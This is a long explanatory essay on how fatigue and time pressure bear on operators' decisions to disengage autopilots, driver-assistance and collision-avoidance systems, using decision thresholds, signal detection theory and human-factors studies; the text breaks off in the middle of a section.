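# How fatigue and time pressure affect operators' decisions to disengage automated control systems

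## What disengaging an automated system means

Automated systems fly airliners for much of a flight, hold cars in their lanes and keep ships on course, while the people in charge mostly watch. *Human Factors of Transitions in Automated Driving* (Lu, Happee and colleagues, 2016) cites Bainbridge's 1983 argument that taking over control is a primary task left to the human who supervises an automated system. The supervisor must also decide when to take over.

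A driver on a motorway at dusk has one system steering and another keeping her distance from the car ahead. The car has held its lane without trouble for an hour, but rain sets in and the lane markings grow faint. If she leaves the automation on and its cameras can no longer detect the markings, the car may drift towards the next lane before she is ready to steer. If she switches it off, she takes over in poor visibility, after an hour of not steering, from a system that may have been working perfectly well. She does not know whether the cameras will lose the markings, and she may have ten minutes to decide or only a few seconds.

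### Disconnecting, overriding, stepping down, stopping

Disengagement means the removal of some or all of an automated system's control, by either the human or the system itself. *A conceptual framework for automation disengagements* (Nordhoff, 2024), which draws on interviews with Tesla drivers, defines it slightly more narrowly as the deactivation of the driving system by either party. Disengagement can be partial because automation often handles only some of the driving. Lu and colleagues divide driving into three tasks (steering, speed control and monitoring) and define the driving state at any moment by who is doing each task. Adaptive cruise control takes over speed only. If automatic steering is also on, the driver is left with monitoring, which she may do constantly, occasionally or not at all. Lu and colleagues count these as three separate states, even though the automation settings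 are the same in each. A driver who looks up from her phone therefore changes state without disengaging anything. If she then takes over the steering but leaves the cruise control on, she has disengaged part of the automation.

The simplest way to disengage an automated system is to disconnect it. On an airliner, each pilot can disconnect the autopilot with a button on the control wheel. In *AC 25.1329-1C* (2014), its guidance on approving autopilots and related equipment, the US Federal Aviation Administration advises manufacturers to put the button where a pilot can find it without looking and press it without shifting grip. A pilot must take over immediately when the autopilot disengages, so US regulations (eCFR) require a visual warning and a sound distinct from all other cockpit warnings.

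An operator overrides an automated system by acting against its command while it stays switched on. The FAA describes an action meant to "prevent, oppose, or alter" what the system is doing "without first disengaging that function". A pilot who pulls on the control column against an engaged autopilot is overriding it. If the pilot pulls hard enough (25 pounds of force on some aircraft types), the autopilot should disconnect, and the override becomes a disengagement. A gentler, sustained pull may not disconnect it, and then pilot and autopilot work against each other. The FAA's guidance singles out the automatic trim, which adjusts the aircraft so that it holds its attitude without constant force on the controls. If the trim runs one way while the pilot pushes the other, the aircraft can lurch when the autopilot finally disconnects. Among the accidents behind the US rule, the Federal Register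 lists an Airbus A300-600 that stalled out of trim, with high engine thrust and its flaps retracted too far, killing 264 people. The regulations have a separate clause on override, which requires that the autopilot not create a potential hazard when the crew applies force against it.

An operator can also step down to a lower level of automation. For example, a pilot might stop the flight computer from steering along the programmed route and dial in a heading for the autopilot to hold. The system can also return to an earlier or default mode without a request from the crew, who may not expect the change. The FAA calls this mode reversion.

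Stopping the whole operation is different from disengaging the automation, which may stay on throughout. A driver can pull over manually, or an automated car can pull itself over. Engineers use the term "minimal risk condition" for the state that such a car is meant to reach when neither it nor the driver can continue. Stopping is often the best choice for a driver who trusts neither herself nor the automation, but an aircraft crew at cruising altitude cannot stop.

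### Who starts the transfer, and whether it is optional

Lu and colleagues classify transfers of control by who starts the transfer, who has control afterwards, and whether the transfer is required. A driver who switches off the cruise control on an empty road because she feels like driving makes an optional transfer, since no rule requires it and both she and the car could have carried on. A transfer is mandatory when a rule requires it or when whoever has control cannot continue, as when a driver realises that the system has failed without a warning.

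In this scheme, transfers of control that the machine starts are always mandatory, because the machine has no preferences and follows its designers' decision rules. Some traffic-jam systems, for instance, switch off once the driver's hands have been off the wheel for 10 to 30 seconds, depending on the manufacturer. The machine can also take control from the driver, as when automatic emergency braking activates after the driver has failed to react.

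When an automated car reaches its limits, it issues a takeover request, a signal for the driver to resume control. Lu and colleagues consider these transfers especially critical for safety because the driver did not choose the moment. Drivers who take over on their own initiative have usually prepared first.

The scheme by Lu and colleagues is useful, but its mandatory category combines two situations that involve quite different decisions. A driver who must take over because the system has failed has to work out that it has failed, while one who must take over because a written rule requires it only has to see that the rule applies. The scheme also classifies only transfers that took place, so it omits cases where a driver should have taken over but did not.

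### Two ways to be wrong

That driver's error is a missed disengagement, which means leaving automation in control when it is failing or outside its limits, or disengaging it too late. *Trust in Automation* (Lee and See, 2004) describes a well-known case at sea. The automated navigation system of the cruise ship *Royal Majesty* malfunctioned, the crew did not intervene, and the ship drifted off course for at least a day before running aground.

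The opposite error is an unneeded disengagement, in which an operator disengages automation that was working properly and would have done better than the human. Lu and colleagues mention a driver who takes control while following closely in a fast convoy of automated cars, where the automation is more capable than the driver. These errors are harder to find in the records than missed disengagements, which can end in a wreck and an investigation, because nobody sees what the automation would have done.

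Reducing one error tends to increase the other. Suppose a steering system lets the car drift noticeably within its lane 1,000 times. Ten of the drifts come from a real failure, and the system would correct the other 990 by itself, more smoothly than the driver could.

| The driver takes over when the drift passes | Failures caught | Missed disengagements | Unneeded disengagements |
|---|---|---|---|
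| 50 centimetres | 6 of 10 | 4 | 20 |
| 30 centimetres | 9 of 10 | 1 | 150 |

By becoming quicker to disengage the system, the operator avoids three missed disengagements but adds 130 unneeded ones. A failing system and a healthy one look alike at first, so she will misjudge some of each wherever she sets her threshold. Better evidence, from a clearer display or a longer look if there is time, can reduce both errors. Changing her willingness to act reduces one only by increasing the other.

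Alarm designers face the same trade-off. Parasuraman and Riley (1997) observed that designers often balance false alarms against missed dangers without considering how rare the dangerous condition is. When it is very rare, even a good alarm will be false most of the time it sounds.

Parasuraman and Riley define four terms. *Use* is operators' voluntary switching on or off of automation. *Misuse* is overreliance on automation, which can lead to monitoring failures and biased decisions. *Disuse* is neglect or underuse, which they attribute mostly to false alarms. *Abuse* is when designers and managers automate a function without due regard for how this affects the people who do the rest of the job. Later writers mainly kept *misuse* and *disuse*. *A Framework of Automation Use* (Dzindolet, Dawe and colleagues, 2001), for example, starts from the observation that operators often underuse automated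 aids and often rely on them too much.

Disuse differs somewhat from unneeded disengagement, and misuse from missed disengagement. Disuse is usually a lasting pattern, as Nordhoff notes in separating it from disengagement. Lee and See's example is the paper-mill operators who rejected automated controllers and so undermined their benefits. An operator who never turns the system on makes no disengagements at all, while a driver who wrongly switches it off once in heavy rain may use it happily for the rest of the year. To call something misuse is to criticize how someone relies on the system, whereas a missed disengagement is simply an event. Even a careful operator who relies on a very reliable system exactly as much as its reliability warrants will eventually miss a disengagement.

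### What makes operators late or wrong

Other terms explain why people make these errors. Complacency means checking automation less often than its reliability and the stakes justify. Infrequent checking is not complacent when the system is reliable and little is at stake, as with a thermostat. Automation bias means relying on an automated recommendation instead of seeking and weighing evidence oneself. Following a wrong recommendation is a commission error. The return-to-manual decrement is the drop in performance when a person resumes a task that automation had been doing. It matters to the decision to disengage because the driver on the motorway should compare the machine's steering with her own in the first moments after taking over, which may be much worse than her usual steering.

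Fatigue can be sleep-related, active or passive. Sleep-related fatigue comes from too little sleep, night work or too many hours awake. Active fatigue comes from long stretches of demanding work. Passive fatigue is a loss of alertness from monitoring with little to do, and a well-rested person can have it.

The time available to the operator runs from the first usable sign of trouble to the point after which no action can prevent the harm. The time required is how long the operator needs to notice the sign, understand it, decide and act. If the time required is longer than the time available, even the right decision comes too late. Fatigue can lengthen the time required, and a late warning from the system shortens the time available.

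### Advisory and mandatory rules

Organisations often try to settle part of the decision in advance by writing a rule. Each rule has a trigger, the observable condition under which it applies. An advisory rule recommends disengagement when the trigger is met but leaves the decision to the operator. A mandatory rule requires a specified action, except in listed cases.

The distinction is less clear for the traffic alert and collision avoidance system (TCAS) carried by airliners. International documents call this class of equipment ACAS. TCAS gives pilots two kinds of message, both of which are advice, judging by their names. A traffic advisory alerts them to another aircraft that may become a threat. A resolution advisory shows them how to climb or descend to avoid it.

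ICAO, the United Nations agency for civil aviation, treats traffic advisories and resolution advisories differently. It asks pilots to prepare for what may follow a traffic advisory. When they receive a resolution advisory, pilots "shall" follow it immediately unless that would jeopardise the safety of the aircraft, and stall, windshear and ground-proximity warnings take precedence. The duty holds even when an air traffic controller has told the crew to do something else. IATA, the airlines' trade association, says the crew "shall disengage the autopilot" and follow the advisory smoothly and promptly, so pilots disengage one automated system in order to follow another. With a trigger, a stated action and a short list of exceptions, this is a mandatory rule, even though the message is called an advisory.

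American guidance is less strict. According to the FAA's *TTP Industry Alert Bulletin* (2022), the pilot flying "should" respond immediately, and there is a second exception, for a crew that can itself assure separation from the other aircraft. An earlier FAA notice, *Responding to a TCAS resolution advisory (RA)*, issued partly because of a mid-air collision over Überlingen in Germany, tells pilots to follow the advisory despite any contradictory visual cue. The two documents are slightly inconsistent. The FAA's *Operational Use of Airborne Collision Avoidance Systems* (2024) is worded as guidance, offering "an acceptable means, but not the only means" of handling such equipment. *Follow the TCAS RA*, from the international pilots' federation IFALPA, takes the stricter view that pilots should be trained always to follow the advisory, even if they believe they have the other aircraft in sight.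 ICAO's procedures explain that the aircraft the pilots can see may not be the one that set off the advisory, and that their eyes are particularly likely to mislead them at night.

The same resolution advisory falls under a mandatory rule in ICAO's wording and under something closer to a very strong recommendation in parts of the FAA's. How binding it is depends on the rule's verb, its exceptions and the authority of whoever wrote it, not on the word "advisory". In the FAA's own scheme of cockpit alerts, an advisory is something the crew must be aware of and may have to act on later, while a warning requires immediate recognition and action. A resolution advisory requires an immediate response, so by that standard it is a warning.

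The short response time explains much of the rule's strictness. According to a safety analysis on ICAO's website, ICAO's manual on these systems assumes that the pilot responds within 5 seconds to the first resolution advisory and within 2.5 seconds to most later ones. Nobody can weigh the reliability of the equipment against a controller's instruction and a pair of lights in the dark in that time, so the people who wrote the rule did most of the weighing in advance. They left the exceptions to the pilot, who must still decide within the same few seconds whether following the advisory would endanger the aircraft.

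## When an operator ought to disengage

Rule-makers can weigh the risks of disengaging against those of leaving the automation on in advance, and write down the result as a standard for judging what operators do. Sheridan and Nadler (2006), in *A Review of Human-Automation Interaction Failures and Lessons Learned*, drew lessons from 37 accidents and from earlier work. One lesson is that disengaging in an emergency has sometimes led to disaster because the manual recovery was wrong or too slow, but so has staying engaged, because the automation could not cope. The operator has to compare those two risks without knowing whether the automation is failing.

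### The threshold

Let *p* be the probability that the automation is failing, given everything the driver on the motorway has noticed. If it is failing, the probability of an accident is *a* if she leaves it on and *m*₁ if she takes over. If it is working and she takes over, the probability of an accident is *m*₀, which is the ordinary risk of driving by hand plus any risk added by the return-to-manual decrement. In this simple version, there are no accidents if she leaves working automation on, and all accidents are equally bad.

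If she leaves the automation on, her risk is *p* × *a*. If she disengages it, her risk is *p* × *m*₁ + (1 − *p*) × *m*₀. She should therefore disengage when

*p* × *a* > *p* × *m*₁ + (1 − *p*) × *m*₀

Multiplying out the last term and moving everything that contains *p* to the left gives

*p* × (*a* − *m*₁ + *m*₀) > *m*₀

and dividing by the bracket gives the threshold:

*p* > *m*₀ / (*a* − *m*₁ + *m*₀)

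If *m*₁ is as large as *a*, the threshold is 1. Taking over then does no good even when the automation is certainly failing.

### A tired operator's threshold

The numbers below are illustrative, not measurements. In both rows, failing automation that stays on causes an accident half the time (*a* = 0.5).

| Operator | *m*₀ | *m*₁ | Disengage when *p* exceeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rested | 0.001 | 0.05 | about 0.2% |
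| Tired | 0.004 | 0.15 | about 1.1% |

Suppose the signs point to a 0.5% chance of failure. In 10,000 such situations, leaving the automation on leads to 25 accidents. Disengaging it leads to about 12 if the operators are rested and about 47 if they are tired, so only the rested operators should disengage. Fatigue that worsens manual control therefore raises the chance of failure at which an operator should disengage, and a tired operator who keeps the automation on is not always making a mistake.

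Most of the rise comes from *m*₀. The threshold would be about 0.9% if fatigue changed only *m*₀, and just under 0.3% if it changed only *m*₁. At such low values of *p*, the automation is nearly always working, so how well the operator handles a routine takeover matters most.

This excuse applies only when *p* is between the two thresholds. At 5%, both operators should disengage, and the tired one more than halves his risk by doing so. The example also holds *a* fixed, although a tired operator who leaves failing automation on may be less likely to catch the failure later. Raising his *a* to 0.8 lowers his threshold to about 0.6%. He may also have a third option, such as stopping the car or handing over to a rested colleague, which could be safer than either disengaging or leaving the automation on.

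The tired crew of a China Airlines Boeing 747 disengaged the autopilot too late in February 1985. Sheridan and Nadler recount that the aircraft lost its rightmost engine near the end of a fatiguing flight from Taipei. The autopilot rolled left to counter the uneven thrust, and the pilot, who had his hands off the controls while he looked for the cause, did not notice how much it was correcting. He switched to manual only after the nose had pitched down and the right wing had dropped, and he regained control at 9,500 feet. His training had called for him to take manual control in such an event. With an engine gone, the chance that the autopilot would reach its limits was surely far above 1%.

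People also do not necessarily adjust in the direction the formula recommends. Inagaki (2003), in *Adaptive Automation*, cites an experiment by Harris, Hancock and Arthur in which people who became fatigued while doing several tasks at once were less likely to switch automation on, even when they were supposed to use it.

### When waiting stops paying

The driver can often look for another second or two before she decides, which improves her estimate of *p*. But if the automation is failing, the car keeps drifting while she looks, and a later takeover is more likely to end badly, so *m*₁ grows.

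Take the most favourable case for waiting, in which a short wait settles the question completely. Let *m*₁′ be the value of *m*₁ after the wait. If the automation turns out to be failing, she takes over at these worse odds. If it turns out to be working, she leaves it on and avoids a needless takeover. Her total risk is *p* × *m*₁′, and waiting is better than disengaging at once as long as

*m*₁′ − *m*₁ < *m*₀ × (1 − *p*) / *p*

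The left side is the danger that delay adds to taking over from failing automation. The right side is the risk of a needless takeover, multiplied by the odds that the automation is working. For the rested driver, suppose *m*₁ starts at 0.05 and rises by 0.01 every second.

| Probability of failure when she starts to look | Longest wait worth making |
|---|---|
| 0.5% | 20 seconds |
| 1% | 10 seconds |
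| 5% | 2 seconds |
| 20% | under half a second |

The more she suspects the automation, the less time she can afford to spend making sure. A real look will not settle everything. If hers misses one failure in ten and wrongly condemns working automation one time in ten, the 20 seconds in the top row shrink to about 15. (A driver who starts below the threshold would leave the automation on anyway, so for her a longer look costs nothing extra.)

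Delay also raises the threshold for taking over, because the operator has less to gain by then. With the rested driver's numbers, the threshold rises from 0.2% to about 1% when *m*₁ reaches 0.4, and to 9% when it reaches 0.49.

### Seeing better and acting sooner

Signal detection theory is the standard account of how a person or a device decides, from noisy evidence, whether a signal is present. Evidence from working automation and evidence from failing automation form two overlapping bell curves. *Sensitivity*, written *d*′, is the distance between the centres of the curves in standard deviations. The *response criterion* is the strength of evidence at which the operator disengages the automation. The higher *d*′ is, the more easily she can tell the two conditions apart. Lowering the criterion makes her disengage more readily without improving that ability.

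In the earlier example of the drifting car, the driver caught 6 of 10 failures when she acted at 50 centimetres and 9 of 10 when she acted at 30. Both results correspond to a *d*′ of about 2.3, so at 30 centimetres she has lowered her criterion without getting better at recognising failures. Whether she should lower it depends on her accident risks. With the rested driver's numbers, acting at 30 centimetres instead of 50 reduces accidents per 1,000 drifts from about 2.3 to 1.1. With the tired driver's, it reduces them only from about 3.0 to 2.5.

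The threshold formula also determines the best criterion. In terms of odds, the operator should disengage when *p* / (1 − *p*) exceeds *m*₀ / (*a* − *m*₁). By Bayes' rule, the odds of a failure after seeing some evidence equal the prior odds times the likelihood ratio, which is how many times as likely that evidence is when the automation is failing as when it is working. Suppose the automation fails once in 100,000 occasions. The rested operator should then disengage when the evidence is at least 220 times as likely under failure, and the tired operator when it is at least about 1,140 times as likely.

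An alarm changes the starting odds. According to *The Responsibility Quantification (ResQu) Model of Human Interaction with Automation* (2018), an operator who knows how good the alarm is should therefore use one criterion when it has sounded and another when it has not. Human and alarm together can reach a sensitivity of at most √(*d*′² of the human + *d*′² of the alarm), so a human with a *d*′ of 1.5 and an alarm with a *d*′ of 2 could reach at most 2.5.

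People seem to get much less than this from their aids. McCarley (2020), in *Benchmarking Automation-Aided Signal Detection*, gave participants an aid with a *d*′ of 3 that provided a yes-or-no judgment and an estimate of its certainty. Their performance was close to that of the least efficient models of how people might combine the aid's judgments with their own, and they used the aid less efficiently than pairs of people used each other's judgments. Designers can make matters worse, since they usually set an alarm's criterion where the alarm performs best alone. *Systems with Human Monitors*, a signal detection analysis, found that this setting does not produce the best performance from the alarm and the human together.

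A rule that requires disengagement at a stated trigger changes the criterion but does not by itself change sensitivity. *Maintaining Human Verification Capacity under Automation* (2026) models the effect of better evidence by fixing the false-alarm rate and varying the precision of the evidence, which comes from baseline information, human skill applied over repeated inspections, and automated checks. As an illustration, a checker who raises false alarms 5% of the time and has a *d*′ of 2 would miss 36% of errors. Doubling the precision of her evidence would cut that to 12%.

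The exception is a rule triggered by an instrument reading that separates failing from working automation better than the operator's own impression does. Such a rule replaces her evidence as well as her criterion, so sensitivity improves. A crude trigger can reduce sensitivity.

### Giving the decision to a human or a machine

The same arithmetic applies to deciding whether a human or a machine should respond to failures. In *Human versus automation in responding to failures*, Sheridan and Parasuraman (2000) proposed comparing the expected value of giving the task to each. Their method requires the probabilities of misses and false alarms for both the human and the machine, the benefits of right decisions and the harms of wrong ones, and the prior probability of a failure.

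Whether a human or a machine should judge when to disengage depends strongly on the prior probability of failure. Consider a hypothetical case in which a miss is 1,000 times as harmful as a false alarm. The human misses 20% of failures and raises false alarms 1% of the time, while the machine misses 5% and raises false alarms 10% of the time. If failures occur on one occasion in 1,000, the machine has the lower expected harm (0.15 against 0.21, with one false alarm as the unit). If they occur on one in 10,000, the human does (0.03 against 0.10), because almost all of the machine's alarms are then false. A list of what humans and machines are each good at is therefore not enough to choose between them.

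Sheridan and Parasuraman's comparison helps a designer choose whether a human or a machine should do a task. Inagaki argues that this choice should sometimes change during the task, because operators get tired and may struggle under time pressure with functions they normally perform better than a machine. His main example is the rejected take-off, where the pilot has to act on an alert that may be false while delay becomes more dangerous. Disengaging an autopilot is a different decision, but it involves the same difficulty.

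If an engine fails as an aircraft accelerates along the runway, the pilot should abandon the take-off only below a speed called V1, which depends on factors such as the aircraft's weight and the length of the runway. Once the aircraft has reached V1, she should continue, climb away and make an emergency landing. The rule is simple, but she may have only one or two seconds to recognise the alert, work out what has happened, decide, and start to slow the aircraft. The alert may also be false, and a burst tyre or a bird strike can produce similar symptoms. Inagaki notes that wrongly rejected take-offs end in runway overruns every year.

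His model calculates the expected loss after an engine-failure alert, allowing for false alerts and for pilots who misread the situation or hesitate. According to the model, the pilot should have authority far below V1, because she has time to check whether the alert is genuine. Just below V1, the computer should have authority if the pilot might hesitate, since hesitation at that point can cause a greater loss than a wrong decision by the computer. Between these speeds, who should have authority depends on the circumstances.

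During takeoff, the usual "engine failure" message means "stop" before V1 and "go" after it, and pilots can misinterpret it. Inagaki, Takae and Moray (1999), in *Decision support information for takeoff safety in the human-centered automation*, tested a display that showed "Go" or "Abort" instead, and it worked better than the conventional one. But Inagaki reports that decisions were still less accurate with this display than when authority passed between pilot and computer.

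*Authority and Responsibility in Human-Machine Systems* (Inagaki and Sheridan, 2012) applies similar reasoning to a driver who fails to brake when the car ahead slows sharply. A warning prevents the accident only if the computer detects both the danger and the driver's failure to brake, and the driver then responds in time. Automatic braking requires only the two correct detections. If the computer is right about the danger 95% of the time and about the driver 99% of the time, and 80% of drivers respond in time, the warning works in about 75% of cases and automatic braking in about 94%. These numbers are again illustrative.

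Automatic braking can never do worse than the warning on this measure, but its mistakes are more dangerous, because a car that brakes for no reason may be hit from behind. The computer can make fewer such mistakes by gathering evidence until the last possible moment. That suits automatic braking, but a warning given that late reaches the driver too late. Systems already in service have to balance making fewer mistakes against warning the driver in time.

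### Whether anyone knows the probabilities

The obvious objection to this analysis is that no operator knows *p*, *a*, *m*₁ or *m*₀, least of all at the end of a night shift, and research on judgment supports it. According to Sheridan and Nadler, people estimate proportions fairly well except when the probability is close to 0 or 1, and they tend to treat one in 100,000 and one in 100 million as much the same. They also often neglect how rare an event is to begin with. The thresholds in the example, 0.2% and 1.1%, are both close enough to 0 for people to estimate poorly.

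An automated system's reliability can also change without any warning to the operator. *Psychometric Characterization of Silent Reliability Degradation Detection* analyses an experiment in which 60 people supervised an automated inspector that looked for scratches on phone screens. The inspector was 75% or 90% reliable at first, and in some scenarios its reliability later fell by 5 or 10 percentage points. The participants had to infer the change from its errors. A fall from 90% to 85% would raise the average number of errors per hundred inspections from 10 to 15, but a system that was still 90% reliable would make at least 15 errors by chance in about 7% of sets of a hundred inspections.

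Operators need not calculate the expected cost of each choice themselves, because designers and rule-makers have the failure records, simulators and time to do it for them. *Operator Responsibility for Outcomes* (2019) gives an example from a control room where an alert indicates that a milk container is empty and ready for cleaning. When the alert sounds and the operator agrees, the container is empty with a probability of 0.99997. Inspecting it needlessly costs 750 shekels, while cleaning a container that still holds milk costs 5,040. The expected cost of inspecting is therefore about 750 shekels, and that of starting the cleaning is well under one shekel. The operator should start the cleaning even when she suspects that the alert is false, and her employer can tell her so in advance.

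I find no such tidy answer for a motorway at dusk.

 

Automatic steering can degrade gradually as rain gets heavier, unlike the milk container, which is either empty or not. *Fuzzy signal detection theory* (Parasuraman, Masalonis and Hancock, 2000) criticizes the standard theory for sorting the world into signal and noise, and offers formulas that allow for states in between. The threshold formula also assumes there are only two states. It further assumes that all accidents are equally bad and that disengaging causes no loss, but these two assumptions are easier to relax. A loss from disengaging, expressed as a fraction of the loss from an accident, is added to *m*₀ in the numerator. A delay or diversion a thousandth as bad as an accident would double the rested operator's threshold.

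Precision matters less than the objection suggests, because an estimate only has to fall on the right side of the threshold. When *p* is 20%, both the rested and the tired operator should disengage, even if the other numbers are off by a lot. The hard cases lie near the threshold, where a rule-maker has her own disadvantage because she knows the average operator but not the one on duty. A trigger set for rested operators will sometimes force tired ones into takeovers that raise their risk. She can set the trigger higher where she expects tired crews, or require an action that depends less on manual skill, such as stopping.

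## What operators go by when they decide

Few operators work out a threshold before disengaging automation. In the early 1990s, John Lee and Neville Moray proposed that operators instead compare their trust in the automation with their confidence in doing the job by hand. They leave the automation on when trust is greater and take over when self-confidence is greater. Two drivers who trust the same steering system equally may therefore switch it off at different times, because one is more confident in her own driving.

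Weighing trust in the automation against self-confidence is a crude version of the threshold formula. Trust stands in for the chance that the automation is failing and the harm if it is, and self-confidence stands in for the risks of taking over. An operator whose trust and self-confidence matched the real risks would usually decide well without calculating them.

### Trust against self-confidence

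Lee and Moray tested the idea on people running a simulated orange juice pasteurisation plant. As Dzindolet and colleagues describe the set-up, participants ran the plant for two hours a day over three days. They could control each of its three subsystems by hand or automatically, and easily switch between the two. One subsystem failed from time to time under both manual and automatic control. After each session, participants rated their trust in the automation and their confidence in their own control.

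*Trust, self-confidence, and operators' adaptation to automation* (Lee, 1992) reports four experiments with a plant of this kind. In the first, a fault affected operators' trust over several trials. In the second, a statistical model that combined trust, self-confidence and each operator's personal leaning accounted for 60.9% to 86.5% of the variation in the use of the three automatic controllers. The third repeated this result with different faults, and operators' personal leanings matched their general attitudes to automation. In the fourth, operators checked the automation more often when they distrusted it, so distrust can lead to closer monitoring as well as to disengagement.

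Those percentages are weaker evidence than they look about when operators disengage automation, though the experiments do provide a good deal of evidence about who uses it. Models of this type usually predict an operator's current action partly from the previous one, and someone who always runs a subsystem by hand is easy to predict. Dzindolet and colleagues note that Lee and Moray's participants differed greatly from one another but rarely changed a setting within a session, even after a failure. Switching was easy, so effort cannot explain this. Perhaps participants had little reason to switch because the faults also occurred under manual control.

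Later research also supports the combination of trust and self-confidence. *Cognitive Modeling for Human-Automation Interaction*, a Purdue University thesis, uses data from 340 participants to fit a model in which the decision to rely on an autonomous system depends on both together. *The influence of trust, self-confidence and task difficulty on automation use* describes a small body of research on automation that people switch on themselves. In that research, the combination seems to affect the decision, but the automation's accuracy and the task's difficulty do not seem to. If that is right, accuracy affects operators' decisions only through what they believe about it, so an improvement they don't notice will not change what they do.

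Changes in mental load can affect operators' decisions, even when they have nothing to do with the automation or the operator's skill. In *The Influence of Cognitive Load on Operator Decision-Making When Using Vehicle Automation*, Wagner gave people a mental task before each simulated drive and then had them decide whether and when to take over. One experiment used an ambiguous road hazard and the other an automation failure. In both, sudden changes in mental load altered how accurately people decided. The effect varied with the level of load and with how far into the experiment the drive came, so designers can't draw a simple rule from it.

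### Appraisal errors and intent errors

In *Operators' automation usage decisions and the sources of misuse and disuse*, Beck, Dzindolet and Pierce (2002) distinguish three errors operators make when choosing between automatic and manual control. In a recognition error, the operator does not realise that both are available. In an appraisal error, she misjudges how well one or both would perform. In an action error, also called an intent error, she knows which is likely to do better but picks the other.

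A tired driver who still judges himself by his rested driving can easily make an appraisal error. With the earlier illustrative numbers, he would take over when the chance of failure is 0.5% and have nearly twice as many accidents as if he had left the automation on.

People misjudge machines as well as themselves. Dzindolet and colleagues told students they would get help spotting camouflaged soldiers in 200 photographs. Some expected help from a computer program and others from a previous participant, and all knew the helper was imperfect. On average, they predicted that the program would make about 14 errors and the person about 46. Dzindolet and colleagues suspect that people also overrate their own ability. These two biases have opposite effects, so an operator with both might disengage too early or too late.

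Better information should correct an appraisal error, but not necessarily an intent error. In another of their experiments, students judged each photograph themselves before seeing the program's answer. Afterwards, they could earn 50 cents in cafeteria coupons for each correct answer on ten randomly chosen photographs, and they chose whether to be paid for their own answers or the program's. Among those who had learned that the program did far better than they had, 81% still chose their own.

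This looks like an intent error, though a student who was wrong on 20% of the photographs would lose only about 50 cents by relying on himself instead of a program that was wrong on 10%. The students' written reasons also suggest more than one cause. In one experiment, nearly a quarter wrote that they trusted the program less than themselves, which is a matter of appraisal. Other students, who had learned that they made about as many errors as their helper, often wrote that switching would not earn them more. They were right, so their choice to rely on themselves was not an error. Dzindolet and colleagues attribute that choice to the feeling of control it gives people.

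Some students felt they should be paid for their own work. Of those with a human helper, 44% gave this kind of reason, compared with 17% of those with the program. An operator who feels that landing the aircraft is her job might keep manual control for a similar reason, although a pilot's sense of duty concerns other people's safety rather than personal reward.

The result also depends on who answers first. When the program answered first, the students made errors on 27% of the photographs it had got wrong and 13% of those it had got right. Dzindolet and colleagues conclude that the students now relied on it too much. The figures show that the program influenced the students, but they do not settle whether the students relied on it more than they should have, because even someone who used a good program perfectly would make more errors where it was wrong.

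The coupon experiments did not vary the stakes, so it is unclear whether people would choose differently with more at stake. Dzindolet and colleagues argue that heavy penalties make people work harder at the task themselves, so soldiers in combat may use automation too little. They cite interviews in which Gulf War soldiers said they had turned off their automated systems. But they also predict that larger rewards or penalties would have made the students neglect the program less, which is hard to reconcile with their argument about soldiers.

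They are more definite about fatigue, and expect tired operators to use automation more, because every extra task takes a tired person more effort. But in an experiment by Harris, Hancock and Arthur, fatigued people were less likely to switch automation on.

### The reasons drivers give

Nordhoff asked drivers directly why they disengage. The 103 interviewees used Tesla's Autopilot, and most also used Full Self-Driving Beta, which extends automated driving beyond highways. Drivers must supervise both systems constantly. Nordhoff sorted the answers into 35 reasons and kept a reason only if at least five people had mentioned it. A program then searched the transcripts for keywords for each reason that appeared within ten words of a term for disengaging. Only some of the counts are listed below.

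| Reason for disengagement | Count |
|---|---|
| Turns other than unprotected left turns | 186 |
| Objects, other vehicles and pedestrians | 149 |
| Anticipated failure | 138 |
| Bad weather | 75 |
| Passenger discomfort | 28 |
| Frustration and stress | 17 |
| Enjoyment of manual driving | 17 |
| Avoiding other drivers' confusion or rage | 12 |
| Fatigue and intoxication | 7 |
| Embarrassment | 2 |

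The counts are of mentions in interviews, not of drivers or disengagements, so one interviewee can add several to a row. Some rows, including those for weather and objects, also cover times when the car disengaged itself. Turns may have come top partly because people also use the word "turn" when they talk about turning the system off.

The method also misses some mentions. Embarrassment has a count of 2, although Nordhoff kept only reasons that at least five people mentioned, and the article quotes three people who mentioned this one. The count of 7 for fatigue and intoxication may also be too low, and it combines tired drivers with those who had been drinking.

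Even perfect counts would not show how likely each condition is to lead to disengagement, because cars turn on every trip, while most drivers are seriously tired on only a few. A tired driver may also overreact to a harmless swerve and then sincerely give the swerve as the reason for disengaging. Nordhoff did not check whether drivers had identified their reasons correctly. The interviewees had volunteered through Tesla forums and social media; 91% were men, and almost a third were engineers.

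In the interviews, drivers explained their decisions by talking far more about the car and the road than about their own condition. One driver took over when a head-on collision seemed possible. The driver said afterwards, "I think that it would have corrected itself", but had worried about what would happen if it did not. Nordhoff notes that some of these disengagements might have been unnecessary. They can still have been good decisions, because it is often right to take over even when the chance of failure is far below 50%.

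The one driver whom Nordhoff quotes on fatigue left Full Self-Driving Beta off for a whole trip, rather than disengaging it partway, because it needed too much supervision from someone that tired. This reasoning contradicts the usual assumption that automation spares a tired person effort. A system that swerves without warning may demand more attention than driving by hand.

Few drivers seem to act on that reasoning. Nordhoff, Stapel and colleagues surveyed 628 people whose cars could control both speed and steering (*Do driver's characteristics, system performance, perceived safety, and trust influence how drivers use partial automation?*, 2023). Of these, 76% agreed that they disengage the automation when they do not trust it, and 68% when driving is fun. Only 26% agreed that they disengage it when they become bored. For noticing that they are becoming sleepy, 22% agreed and 62% disagreed.

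Nordhoff and colleagues regard the low figure for sleepiness as a serious safety concern. The survey covered drivers' habits, and only for occasions when they notice that they are sleepy, so the figure does not mean that sleepy drivers disengage on 22% of trips. The other drivers are not necessarily wrong to keep the automation on, given their higher threshold, though the questions about disengagement did not cover stopping to rest.

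The survey also shows a limit to Lee and Moray's account. Drivers with more trust in the automation used it more and were less likely to disengage it for being unnecessary or distracting. But trust had almost no relation to whether they disengaged it when sleepy (a standardised coefficient of 0.007, where 0 means no relation). The survey did not measure confidence in manual driving in a comparable way, so it cannot test the full comparison between trust and confidence. Its main model accounted for about 31% of the variation in reported use, far less than Lee's model did in the pasteurisation plant. This is unsurprising, because a single questionnaire cannot track how one person's trust and behaviour change together.

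### The urge to step in

Operators also sometimes intervene just because nothing is happening. In *Do Not Adjust Your Set!*, Bogg and Birrell (2026) asked 24 people to monitor videos from simulated fleets of three, five, seven or nine automated vehicles. Monitoring each fleet took 15 minutes. The vehicles stopped from time to time, and participants had to decide whether a stopped vehicle was stuck and needed a second remote operator to take over. Each video had a timer showing how long the vehicle had been stationary, a message giving the reason, and a coloured border that normally turned amber after ten seconds.

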